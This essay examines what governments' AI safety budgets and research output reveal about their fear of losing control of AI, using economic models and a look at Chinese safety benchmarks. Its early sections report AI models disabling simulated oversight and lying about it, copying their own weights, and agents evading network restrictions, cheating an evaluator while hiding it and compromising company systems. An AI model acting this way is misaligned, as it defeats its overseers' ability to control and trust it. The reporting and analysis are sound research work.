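# What National Spending and Research Output on AI Safety Show About Governments' Concern Over Loss of Control

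## Why look at spending to learn what a government believes

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. Governments have acknowledged the danger since at least 2023, when the declaration from the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, listed issues of control among the risks of the most advanced AI. It is harder to establish how strongly any one government believes in the danger, and other governments have a practical reason to want to know. Officials might, for example, be weighing an agreement with a rival to limit the most capable systems. If the rival's leaders fear losing control of such systems, they have their own reason to keep to the limit. If they think the danger is imaginary, they might still sign for other reasons, but the agreement would last only as long as those reasons did. Because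 the officials cannot observe the rival's private deliberations, they can look to its spending for evidence of what its leaders believe.

Statements alone are weak evidence of what a government believes, because a minister can call a danger grave whether or not anyone in the ministry believes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, gives a whole section to loss of control. A British and an Indian minister each signed a foreword. Neither mentions loss of control, and the Indian minister ties AI safety mainly to inclusion and the readiness of institutions. A reader could learn almost nothing from these forewords about which government fears uncontrollable AI more, and would learn little more if both ministers had called the danger grave. Staff time is better evidence. The UK AI Security Institute,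 a safety institute (a state-backed body that tests advanced AI and researches its risks), supplies part of the report's secretariat, and its staff cannot spend those hours on anything else.

Revealed concern is the level of worry about a danger that an observer infers from the resources an actor commits, rather than from what the actor says. The idea is appealing and has a long history in economics, where critics have also been showing its flaws for decades.

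### What there is to be concerned about

Bengio and colleagues count a situation as loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They focus mainly on the active form, in which AI systems undermine human control, rather than the passive form, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for so many decisions. The active form requires three conditions. The systems must have sufficient capabilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. They must have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, either because someone directs them to or because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals that conflict with what their developers or users intend. And people must have deployed them in a setting that gives them the opportunity to do so, for instance with access to cloud computing or permission to move money.

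Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and found that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed to cause a loss of control, but lacked the capabilities themselves. In laboratory tests, models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. Leading models regularly identified test prompts as tests. In at least one study, researchers presented a model with code and weights as its own, and it copied them to new servers. These behaviours mostly appeared one at a time and in rudimentary form, and usually the models failed in basic ways or evaluators noticed. To cause a loss of control, AI systems would have to combine many such abilities over long periods outside the laboratory. Experts disagree widely on whether that will happen. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think that AI will never develop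 the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of losing control is uncertain and the potential severity is extreme.

Events since then have changed the first half of that assessment. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief published in September 2026 by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) did during cybersecurity training and evaluations at the American company OpenAI between May and July 2026. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual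 steps. The UN General Assembly established the panel of 40 experts, which Bengio co-chairs. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said that all three conditions had now come together in a real system. The panel also sets a lower bar for loss of control, counting any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, even if they could recover later. It gives no probability or date for a severe case.

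For an observer of governments, the expert disagreement matters more than either definition. If the science were settled, an observer could assume that any competent government accepted it, and there would be little to infer. Because it isn't, officials in two countries can read the same pages and reach different conclusions about how alarmed to be. Timing also matters, because officials who set a budget in early 2026 did so before the incident at OpenAI, so that budget can't reflect any fear the incident caused.

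### Choices as evidence of a ranking

The economic idea behind revealed concern goes back to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 proposed to rid the theory of consumer behaviour of "any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in lecture notes by the economist Alan Isaac). Economists had explained purchases by the satisfaction, or utility, that goods gave, which nobody could observe. Samuelson started from the purchases instead. If a shopper with a fixed budget buys basket *x* when basket *y* would have cost no more at the same prices *p* (*p·x* ≥ *p·y*), the shopper has shown that *x* ranks at least as high as *y*. This inference depends on the budget being limited, because a shopper with unlimited money gives up nothing by buying *x* and so reveals no preference between the two.

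The ranking is meaningful only if the choices are consistent. Economists call the minimum requirement the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that someone who picks *x* when *y* is available must not pick *y* on another occasion when *x* is also available. In an invented example, a government divides its AI budget between safety research and computing power, and an observer compares two packages. Package A holds 20 units of safety research and 80 of computing, and package B holds 50 of each.

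| | Price of a safety unit | Price of a computing unit | Budget | Cost of A | Cost of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | A |
| Year 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 125 | 110 | 125 | B |

In the first year, the government could afford either package and chose A, which shows that it likes A at least as much as B. In the second year, safety research costs 50% more, and the government buys B even though it could buy A with money to spare. This violates the axiom. A more natural explanation than irrationality is that something happened between the two budgets, perhaps an incident, that led officials to believe the danger is larger than they had thought. On this explanation, their goals, including staying in control of their own machines, have not changed.

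The example also shows where Samuelson's idea fits governments badly. His observer wants to learn what the shopper likes and assumes the shopper knows what is in the basket. Presumably every government would rather keep control of AI than lose it, so an observer of governments wants to learn how likely officials think that loss is. The observer can infer this from a purchase only by also accounting for everything else that went into the decision.

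### What a choice leaves hidden

Philosophers have made roughly this complaint against revealed preference in general. Daniel Hausman (2012) rejects the view that a preference is just the ranking implicit in a person's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences sets out the argument by contrasting two decisions. Someone choosing between two sweets may only need to like one better, while someone choosing a university course has to form beliefs about where each course leads and then value those outcomes. Two students with the same ambitions can enrol in different courses because they disagree about where those courses lead.

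Public spending on AI safety is much more like the university course. Two governments might both put the chance of losing control of AI at one in ten. In one, the science ministry funds a good deal of safety research because it thinks research can lower that chance. The other funds none because its officials think the research will fail or that American companies will do it anyway. An observer who judged concern by spending would wrongly conclude that the second government was much less worried.

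Spending can also mislead when a government is following a norm. The economist Amartya Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) illustrates the problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If both stay silent out of duty, someone who equates choice with preference will wrongly conclude that each likes that outcome best or cares about the other's sentence. Each would still prefer the shorter sentence he could get by confessing, but followed a rule. Governments often follow such rules. A state may set up a safety institute because its allies have done so and its ministers would look negligent at the next summit without one. Another may be worried and spend nothing because its officials believe companies should pay to make their own products safe.

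Choices also depend on which options are available. In one example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange, even though she did not want the orange. In another, a visitor stays for tea at a friend's house, but on the next visit hurries home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer has changed what the visitor thinks of the friend. Similarly, a ministry may turn down a safety programme because it would use up the last of a shared science fund and anger other departments, then accept the same programme a year later, when the fund is larger. A rival's offer of joint research may also change what officials think of the rival, and therefore what they think of research they were content to fund a month earlier.

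Constraints make a government's preferences, if anything, harder to infer from spending than a shopper's. To infer preferences from purchases, as Samuelson proposed, the observer must know what else the shopper could have bought. An outsider usually sees the programme a government funded but seldom the proposals it rejected, and cannot tell whether a small safety budget reflects indifference, a legislature that refused to approve more, or a shortage of people to hire.

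One might also ask whether a government can believe or fear anything. According to the same encyclopedia, philosophers who treat preferences as states of mind deny that institutions have them, though they allow that an institution's behaviour may look like choice according to a ranking. Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, has an account that suits states rather well, in which preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and different causes can underlie the same disposition. A government's concern about loss of control can then mean its disposition to give things up to prevent it, given the assumptions that the people in charge of the money work from. The cause might be a frightened minister in one country and a cautious committee of engineers in another. Concern in this sense may not be permanent, since a change of minister can end it.

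Spending is still evidence of what a government believes, but it doesn't measure concern directly, and a government that spends twice as much is not necessarily twice as worried. If an observer knows something about a government's options, its habits and whether it thinks research works, then what it pays for makes some beliefs more likely and others less. Official statements are also evidence. In the same article, Sen objected to the way revealed preference had discredited talking as a way of learning about other people. What officials say about why they funded a programme is often the best guide to which of several motives led them to do so.

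### From a belief to a published figure

Several steps separate what officials believe from what an outsider can count. Ministers or senior officials think, with some degree of confidence, that AI could escape human control. They then make a budget decision, weighing that concern against deficits, elections and every other department's demands. The decision creates a programme, which may have "safety" in its title but work on something else, since the term can also cover security and even control of content. The programme pays researchers, if it can find them. Some of their results appear in journals and public accounts, and some remain secret. An outside observer counts what is published and reasons back through all these steps to the belief.

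The process can go wrong at any of these steps. Spending figures understate a government's concern when research is secret or left to private companies, and overstate it when projects are loosely labelled as AI safety or funded for prestige. A figure of zero could mean that officials see no danger, that they see one but doubt research would help, that they approved money nobody spent, or that the research is secret.

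Observers mostly work with four kinds of figure:

- A budget measures what officials were prepared to give up for a purpose. The number depends heavily on the stage it comes from: authorisation is permission to spend, appropriation is money that the legislature has actually granted, and outturn is money that has left the account.
- The existence and size of a safety institute measure standing capacity, meaning the staff and equipment that a government keeps ready from one year to the next.
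- A paper count measures what a country's researchers publish on AI safety, whoever paid them. A company or a foreign charity may have funded the work.
- A share, such as safety spending divided by all AI spending, measures priority. It can fall while concern rises. If safety money doubles from 10 to 20 while all AI money grows from 1,000 to 4,000, the share drops from 1% to 0.5%.

A comparison of the two leading AI powers shows how hard it is to infer a government's beliefs from its visible activity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments and international bodies. The list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, so ranking governments by it would put Chinese concern above American, although China's nomination was a public act that cost next to nothing. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*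 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced AI but decided not to release it publicly. American officials had plainly done some work on dangerous AI, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it dealt with loss of control or what it cost.

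## How a belief about risk would turn into a budget

If a government worried only about loss of control and set its safety budget the way an economist would, it would increase research spending until an extra dollar was expected to prevent only a dollar of damage. No government works quite like this, but the exercise gives an exact figure for what a government with a given belief about the risk would spend. Working backwards shows what an observer would need to know to infer that belief from a budget.

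### The calculation and its inverse

Let *p* be the probability that officials give to a catastrophe if they spend nothing, *D* the damage it would do in dollars, *S* the amount they spend, and *k* the effectiveness of the spending. Research lowers the probability from *p* to *pe*^(−*kS*). The exponential builds in diminishing returns: if the first billion dollars removes a tenth of the risk, the second removes a tenth of what remains. The government wants to minimise its spending plus the damage it still expects:

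*S* + *pDe*^(−*kS*)

One more dollar adds a dollar to the first term and takes *kpDe*^(−*kS*) dollars off the second. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, and taking logarithms gives the best budget:

*S*\* = ln(*pkD*)/*k* if *pkD* is greater than 1, and *S*\* = 0 otherwise

The product *pkD* is the expected damage that the first dollar of spending prevents. If it is less than a dollar, the government is better off keeping the money, even if its officials sincerely fear the danger.

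An observer has the opposite problem, since the budget is public and the belief is not. For any budget above zero, rearranging the formula gives

*p* = *e*^(*kS*)/(*kD*)

If the loss would be $30 trillion, roughly a year of American output, and the budget is $10 million, the implied probability is about 0.03% when *k* is 0.1 per $1 billion and about 3.3% when *k* is 0.001. The same budget is therefore consistent with beliefs about the risk that differ a hundredfold, depending on how well officials think research works. The table adds two more values of *k*, and its last column calculates the budget for a government that believes the probability is 1%.

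| *k* per $1 billion | Risk removed by the first $1 billion | *p* implied by a $10 million budget | Best budget if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.33% | $110 billion |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.03% | $34 billion |
| 1 | 63% | 0.003% | $5.7 billion |

The last column rises and then falls because officials who think research is nearly useless fund none, while those who think it works very well need comparatively little of it. Officials who are equally afraid of AI can therefore set a low budget out of either pessimism or optimism about research.

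The damage is as hard to estimate as the effectiveness. American regulators value a life at around $10 million, which for 340 million people comes to $3.4 quadrillion, more than a hundred times the figure in the example. Using that number divides every implied probability by more than a hundred. When the budget is small, *e*^(*kS*) is very close to 1 and the formula simplifies to *p* ≈ 1/(*kD*). A small positive budget therefore roughly fixes the product of belief, effectiveness and damage, but an observer can't calculate any one of them without knowing the other two.

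The size of the budget also has almost no effect on the result of that formula. With *k* at 0.1, raising spending from $10 million to $1 billion moves the implied probability only from 0.033% to 0.037%. A small positive budget is the best choice only if the government's estimate of the probability is just above the threshold. With *k* at 0.001, a government that thought the probability was 3% would spend nothing, and one that thought it was 10% would spend about $1.1 trillion. So a government that spends $10 million either has an estimate almost exactly at the threshold or, much more likely, is deciding in some other way.

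Whatever the value of *k*, the implied probability cannot fall below *eS*/*D*, which is about one in a million when *S* is $10 million and *D* is $30 trillion. There is no matching upper bound. Gordon and Loeb proved in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best investment in information security never exceeds about 37% (1/*e*) of the expected loss. The lower bound is a version of that result, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to controls on AI agents.

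Nobody has measured *k* for research on loss of control. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents one of the more detailed recent models. In it, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, stronger models and safety research, and the safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk. In the main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety, most heavily in the early months, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Gan acknowledges that these numbers rest on judgments about risk. The model assumes how effective safety research is, so it can't be used to estimate *k*. It also suggests that a single *k* is too simple, because early research protects against more of the danger still to come, and some safety work makes AI more capable, which could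 leave officials unsure whether a given project lowers the risk at all.

### When someone else is already paying

Companies, charities and other states also pay for safety research. If they have already spent *R*, and everyone can use the results, the government starts from a lower risk, and the inverse formula becomes

*p* = *e*^(*k*(*S*+*R*))/(*kD*)

Suppose *k* is 1 per $1 billion. If no one else has spent anything, a $10 million budget implies a probability of about 0.003%. If others have spent $5 billion, the same budget implies about 0.5%, which is 148 times as high. Because the $5 billion has already removed more than 99% of the original risk, a government that still wants to add money must have thought the risk was large to start with. Others' spending matters much less when research is less effective. With *k* at 0.1, the same $5 billion raises the implied probability by about 65%,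 and with *k* at 0.001, by 0.5%.

A government in this position wants total spending to reach ln(*pkD*)/*k* and pays only for what others don't, so two equally worried states can spend very different amounts. Suppose both believe there is a 1% chance of catastrophe and *k* is 0.1, but the larger state stands to lose $30 trillion and the smaller one $15 trillion. If each were the only funder, the larger would spend $34 billion and the smaller $27 billion. When both can fund research, the larger still spends $34 billion, and the smaller spends nothing because this already buys more research than it would have funded itself. If they decided jointly, they would count both countries' losses and spend $38 billion in total.

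Economists call this free riding, and it arises with any public good, which benefits everyone who wants it whether or not they paid. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser used it to explain why small members of NATO spent a smaller share of their income on defence than large ones. In their model, an ally's defence spending works like a gift of income, and the country that receives it spends part of the gift on other things. In their extreme example, once the imaginary nation Big Atlantis has bought all the defence it wants, its ally Little Atlantis has no reason to buy any. The alliance also ends up with too little defence, because each member stops buying when the next unit is no longer worth the cost to itself, even though the others would also benefit.

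Olson and Zeckhauser tested the idea on the 14 NATO members for which they had 1964 figures. Members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of them on defence. The rank correlation was 0.49, which is statistically significant but leaves many exceptions. The United States spent 9% of its national product and Luxembourg 1.7%, but Portugal, with the second-smallest economy, spent 7.7%, the second-highest share. Olson and Zeckhauser explained that Portugal was also using its forces against the independence movement in Angola, and that the more a country gets for itself from its spending, the less it holds back in the hope that others will pay. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders*, which presents evidence against the theory, says the meaning of the free-rider claim was still in doubt more than twenty years later.

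The theory of free riding partly fits safety research. If a British institute publishes a method for detecting deception in AI models, an Indian ministry can use it for free, so a small budget in India would be poor evidence of indifference. But a state that funds safety research also gets things it can't get from other countries' work, such as staff who can test the systems its agencies use, or findings it prefers to keep secret. Free riding is a weaker explanation for not funding these. It is also a weaker explanation for low spending by a very large state, which can rely less on other governments, though even the largest state can leave the work to companies.

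Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for one case in which allies do not cut their defence spending as others raise theirs. In an all-out war or a time of exceptional insecurity, a country may put every gain into more defence, as Britain roughly did between 1941 and 1944 while American strength grew. If several governments raised their safety budgets together after a serious accident, and kept raising them as the others did, fear would explain the shared increase better than it explains any one of those budgets alone.

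### Jones's estimate for a whole country

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, worked the forward problem in much more detail. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers extinction, from misuse as well as from an AI that escapes control, so the danger is both more severe and broader in origin than loss of control. A representative person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk, and values survival for the sake of future consumption. If spending is *x*, the risk is

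*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*)

Here *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the fraction of it that money can remove, and *α* is the effectiveness of spending, which plays the same role as *k*. The first term is the risk that remains however much is spent. At the optimum, the ratio of mitigation spending to consumption equals the product of the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, the risk itself, and the value of a remaining life measured in years of consumption. With what Jones considers low values for the first two, this gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

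For the full calculation, Jones sets the risk at 1% over ten years, assumes that money can remove half of it, and assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which brings the risk down to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a good deal:

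| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

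The best level of spending again falls when research works very badly and when it works very well. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including risks from 0 to 2%. The average best share was 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of the runs it was zero. In those runs, most of which combined a low risk with ineffective spending, the first dollar prevented less than a dollar of expected damage. Jones calculates that at the baseline the first dollar prevents about three dollars of expected damage, so cutting effectiveness to a fifth is enough to make the best share zero.

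In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP on reducing the risk, which is over $310 billion a year and far more than it spends now. A simple check suggests that his detailed results are too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American, at $85,000 of GDP a head. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $25,000 at the $7.5 million Jones assigns to a life by the end of the decade. The problem appears to be the units in the March 2025 version, which counts the research from ten years of spending but the lost consumption from only one. If all ten years of lost consumption are counted, the best budget at the baseline is zero, and the risk has to exceed 2% before any spending is worth its cost.

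Spending 1% of GDP could still be justified. Ten years at that rate would cost about $8,500 per American, which is worth paying if it lowers the risk by a little over a tenth of a percentage point. But research would have to be more than three times as effective as the baseline assumes, and nobody knows whether it is.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a large number by a different method. They find that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, even at the low estimates of risk that they associate with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for doubting the danger. But they assume that giving up this consumption guarantees the good outcome, so their figure measures the value of complete safety. A finance ministry considering a research programme also has to estimate how much safety the programme would deliver.

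### Inferring an agency's priorities from many decisions

One budget is not enough to separate belief from effectiveness and damage, but a long series of decisions might help. In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, McFadden (1975) developed a method for inferring the rule an organisation behaves as if it follows, whatever its staff say or think they are doing. The case was a state highway agency's choice of freeway routes. McFadden (1976), the empirical companion, identifies the agency as the California Division of Highways.

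The method treats each decision as a choice from a list. Every route has measurable features, such as its construction cost and the number of homes in its path. The agency gives each route a score, which is a weighted sum of those features plus a random part for what the observer can't see. In the usual version, multinomial logit, the probability of choosing route *i* is *e*^(*Vᵢ*) divided by the sum of *e*^(*Vⱼ*) over all the listed routes, where *V* is the score without the random part. The observer finds the weights that make the agency's actual choices most probable. The ratio of the weight on homes to the weight on cost gives an implicit price for a home. If two routes are otherwise alike, but one costs $10 million more and spares 50 homes, an agency that is equally likely to choose either is treating each home as worth $200,000. McFadden also tested whether political factors affected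 the choice of route.

Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992), in *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, did something similar with risk. They studied 242 decisions by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 1975 and 1989 on whether to ban a cancer-causing pesticide for a particular crop. Their data were nearly ideal because the EPA had published its own estimates of the cancer risk and of farmers' losses for many of these uses, and the public record showed which interest groups had commented. The agency weighed risks against costs. Higher risks to the workers applying the pesticide made a ban more likely, and larger losses to farmers made it less likely. Comments from environmental groups raised the chance of a ban, and comments from growers lowered it.

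The EPA acted as if preventing one cancer case was worth $35 million among workers who applied pesticides but only $60,000 among people who ate the food. Cropper and colleagues suggest that officials may care more about a small, identifiable group whose members each face a high risk, or that they may have discounted the estimates for food, which were widely known to be too high. The 242 decisions, even with the agency's own figures attached, don't show whether the gap came from what officials valued or from what they believed about the risk.

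The method is much harder to apply to AI safety budgets because it requires knowing which options officials rejected, and outsiders seldom do. *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure* (Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the planners of California's high-speed rail by constructing alternative networks and calculating the economic gains from each. A comparable study of AI safety would also need the reduction in risk that officials expected from each programme a ministry considered. Officials are unlikely to have estimated how far a given grant would lower the chance of losing control of AI. There are also very few decisions to study, perhaps one or two budgets a year in each country, and beliefs change between them.

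### If governments do not optimise

One could object that governments don't set budgets by minimising expected losses. William Niskanen argued that public bureaus try to maximise their own budgets, a claim that Conybeare examines critically in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*. Olson and Zeckhauser also remark that governments find it very hard to raise taxes enough to lift spending far above its customary level. That would stop even an alarmed ministry from increasing its spending from $10 million to the tens of billions in the table above.

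Asteroids make a good test because both the risk and the remedy are better understood than for AI. In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) estimates a 2.4 in a million chance each year that an asteroid will destroy all or a large part of the United States. Chevalier guesses that the American asteroid programme, which includes a 2022 mission that changed an asteroid's path, has halved this risk. If the programme cost $3 billion, a generous estimate, and each dollar bought the same protection, the government has acted as if an American life were worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark that Chevalier takes from Jones. Anyone who used the official value of a life to infer the government's belief from its spending would therefore get a risk about ten times too low.

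Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% thought the agency should stay out of it, so public indifference doesn't explain the gap. Congress ordered NASA in 2005 to find most of the larger nearby asteroids, but at first left the work largely unfunded. Chevalier offers several possible reasons for the low spending, including that people find tiny probabilities hard to judge and that much of the benefit goes to other countries. Both apply to AI, where the probability is also in dispute. The estimates behind the calculation are rough, so the factor of ten could be quite a bit smaller or larger, but there is no reason to expect a government to be more exact about a danger it understands less well.

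In an essay for Access Magazine, McFadden partly defended models like these. He recalled forecasting in the early 1970s that a new rail system in the San Francisco area would carry 6.3% of trips to work. The official forecast was about 15%, and the true figure in 1975 was 6.2%. He admitted that his forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, since it overestimated how far people would walk to a station. He argued that such models often come close because people learn rules that keep them from acting clearly against their own interests, even if they never calculate anything. Commuters can learn such rules because they travel every day and notice when they are late. The EPA may also have learned some from hundreds of similar cases. The defence is weakest for a cabinet deciding how much to spend on loss of control, because it has no comparable experience to learn from.

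Even if officials don't optimise, the model can still put a lower bound on their belief, as long as they wouldn't knowingly spend more on protection than the expected loss. Spending *S* then can't exceed *pD*, so a $10 million budget against a $30 trillion loss implies that they put the probability of that loss at one in three million or higher. The bound doesn't hold if they are paying for something else, such as prestige or support for industry.

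Changes in a country's spending are better evidence of its government's concern than the level of spending. If a government doubles its safety budget soon after an accident, while its institutions and the amount that others spend stay the same, then probably either its fear or its faith in research has grown. Officials' statements can help distinguish the two, and so can measures outside the research budget. A government that fears AI but doubts that research will help has reason to restrict what companies may build, which may cost its treasury very little.

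## What counts as AI safety research

Comparing what two governments spend on AI safety first requires deciding which projects to count. Broadly defined, AI safety research includes all research on making AI reliable, secure, fair, explainable or harmless. The narrow definition includes only loss-of-control research, which aims to keep advanced AI under human direction.

Suppose a ministry spends $10 million on each of six projects and calls all of them safety. One works on alignment, one tests whether models can evade oversight, one protects chatbots from attack, one studies whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon, one looks for racial bias, and one stops models from criticising the government. The ministry will announce $60 million in safety spending. The total is $50 million under the broad definition, if the observer excludes the project that stops criticism, and $20 million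 under the narrow definition, which covers only the first two projects.

### From alignment to censorship

Alignment researchers try to keep AI systems from becoming misaligned, and interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model, so that people don't have to rely on the model's descriptions of itself. Both kinds of research bear directly on loss of control. For example, Zhou Bowen, director of the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented a plan for researchers to use interpretability to intervene directly in a model's workings, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of state-linked Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American safety institutes.

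Tests for dangerous capabilities and inclinations also bear directly on loss of control if they cover something an AI system would need to escape human control. Shi and Xiong's *CRiskEval* is a Chinese dataset for measuring how strong models' stated inclinations are to, for example, acquire resources or coordinate with others for malicious ends.

Research on robustness to attack is less directly connected to loss of control. A typical project studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The attacker is a person, but someone who can remove a model's safeguards can also use it for something its developers would have stopped. Developers also use AI models to monitor other models, and a monitor is of little use if the model it monitors can fool it.

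Researchers who study misuse examine whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. The cyber research overlaps with loss of control, since the OpenAI agents that got around network restrictions in 2026 used the same skills a human hacker would. The biological research overlaps less, because someone who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help still controls the chatbot, although a system that had already escaped could use the same knowledge.

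Fairness, privacy and political content have almost nothing to do with loss of control. A hiring system that rejects women does harm while its owner still fully controls it. FlagEval, a testing platform run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, checks whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) but does not test whether a model could cause harm autonomously.

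Whether research on blocking political content makes AI "harmless" depends on who decides what is harmful. A comparison of governments should exclude this research from even the broad total, because otherwise a government would seem more worried about AI the more it censored. Published counts of safety papers, including those by the Emerging Technology Observatory in Washington and Concordia AI in Beijing, don't all include the same kinds of research.

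### One word for safety and security

The problem is worse in Chinese, where *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. An "AI *anquan*" budget could pay for alignment, protecting servers from hackers or censoring chatbots. The word "controllable", which often appears beside it in official documents, is ambiguous too. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites the analyst Matt Sheehan, who found that the party's calls for safe, reliable and controllable AI had mostly meant national security and the state's control over the technology, not people's control over a particular system.

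Some critics think AI safety in China still mainly means content control. The China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and politics, examined standards that China's internet regulator released in 2025. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. A body involved in drafting the standards also helped write a set of sample questions that treats Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a pledge on AI safety in December 2024 contributed to the standards, so the group doubts that the pledge meant what Western readers took it to mean. In 2026, the *Digital Rights Report* from Human Rights in China described how Moonshot's model Kimi K3 changed the subject when asked to evaluate Xi Jinping but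 gave a direct answer about Donald Trump.

There is also good evidence that *anquan* covers technical loss of control. A 2023 paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, warned that powerful models could surpass human intelligence and become the dominant force on Earth. In context, this almost certainly meant people losing control of AI. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, included the same danger in a risk framework in September 2024. In March 2026 the committee set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou, who called at its first meeting for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

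The critics are nevertheless right about what companies have to do. A company must satisfy the content rules before it can launch a chatbot in China, whereas TC260's 2024 framework was voluntary. The committee's early technical guidance on generative AI encouraged developers to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement but specified no tests for them. A later draft of the corresponding national standard dropped the passage. The priorities that TC260 published in April 2026 include AI agents and safety guardrails, either of which could involve loss of control, alongside data security and services that imitate people. The word *anquan* alone doesn't show which side a Chinese project falls on, so an observer has to look at what the project tests.

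### The CAICT benchmark, item by item

CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark is a good test case for this because it covers nearly every meaning of *anquan*. CAICT launched it in April 2024 with an industry alliance it leads. The full set had 400,000 questions in Chinese, and the first round put 7,343 of them to eight language models. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists 12 categories for that round. Only one, anti-human tendencies, has much to do with loss of control. Three others cover bias (by ethnicity, religion and gender), and the remaining eight cover pornography, violence, hazardous chemicals, personal data, company secrets, intellectual property, psychological pressure, and public order and morality.

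The scoring also suited content control better. CAICT gave each model two scores. The responsibility score was the share of questions the model answered accurately and appropriately, and the safety score also counted refusals as successes. A model that refused every question would have got a perfect safety score.

The table sorts the benchmark's items as CAICT described them in August 2024 and the parts it added in version 2.0 in February 2026.

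| Part of the benchmark | Items | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Social ethics | Bias, mental health, physical health, insults and hatred, public order and morality | None |
| Social ethics, under "AI consciousness" | Appeals for rights, anti-human inclinations | Possibly direct |
| Data security | Personal privacy, corporate secrets | None |
| Bottom lines and red lines | Politically sensitive content, illegal content | None |
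| Attack methods | Jailbreaks, and hidden instructions that hijack a model | Indirect |
| Frontier safety (2026) | Self-awareness, deception, loss of control | Direct |
| Frontier safety (2026) | Misuse in dangerous fields | Indirect |
| Scenario safety (2026) | Use in energy, finance and transport | Mostly none |
| Emerging applications (2026) | AI agents and the platforms they run on | Depends on the test |

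One of the benchmark's "AI consciousness" items may be about either rights or power. The Chinese words for "rights" (权利) and "power" (权力) differ by one character and are both pronounced *quanli*. The published chart uses "rights", but it has other typing errors, so CAICT may have meant to test whether models seek power, which would be central to loss of control. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* considers "rights" more likely, while *Abandoned?*, from political scientist Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, translates the item as "Appeal for power". Either way, the test apparently examines what a model says, which may not match what it would do.

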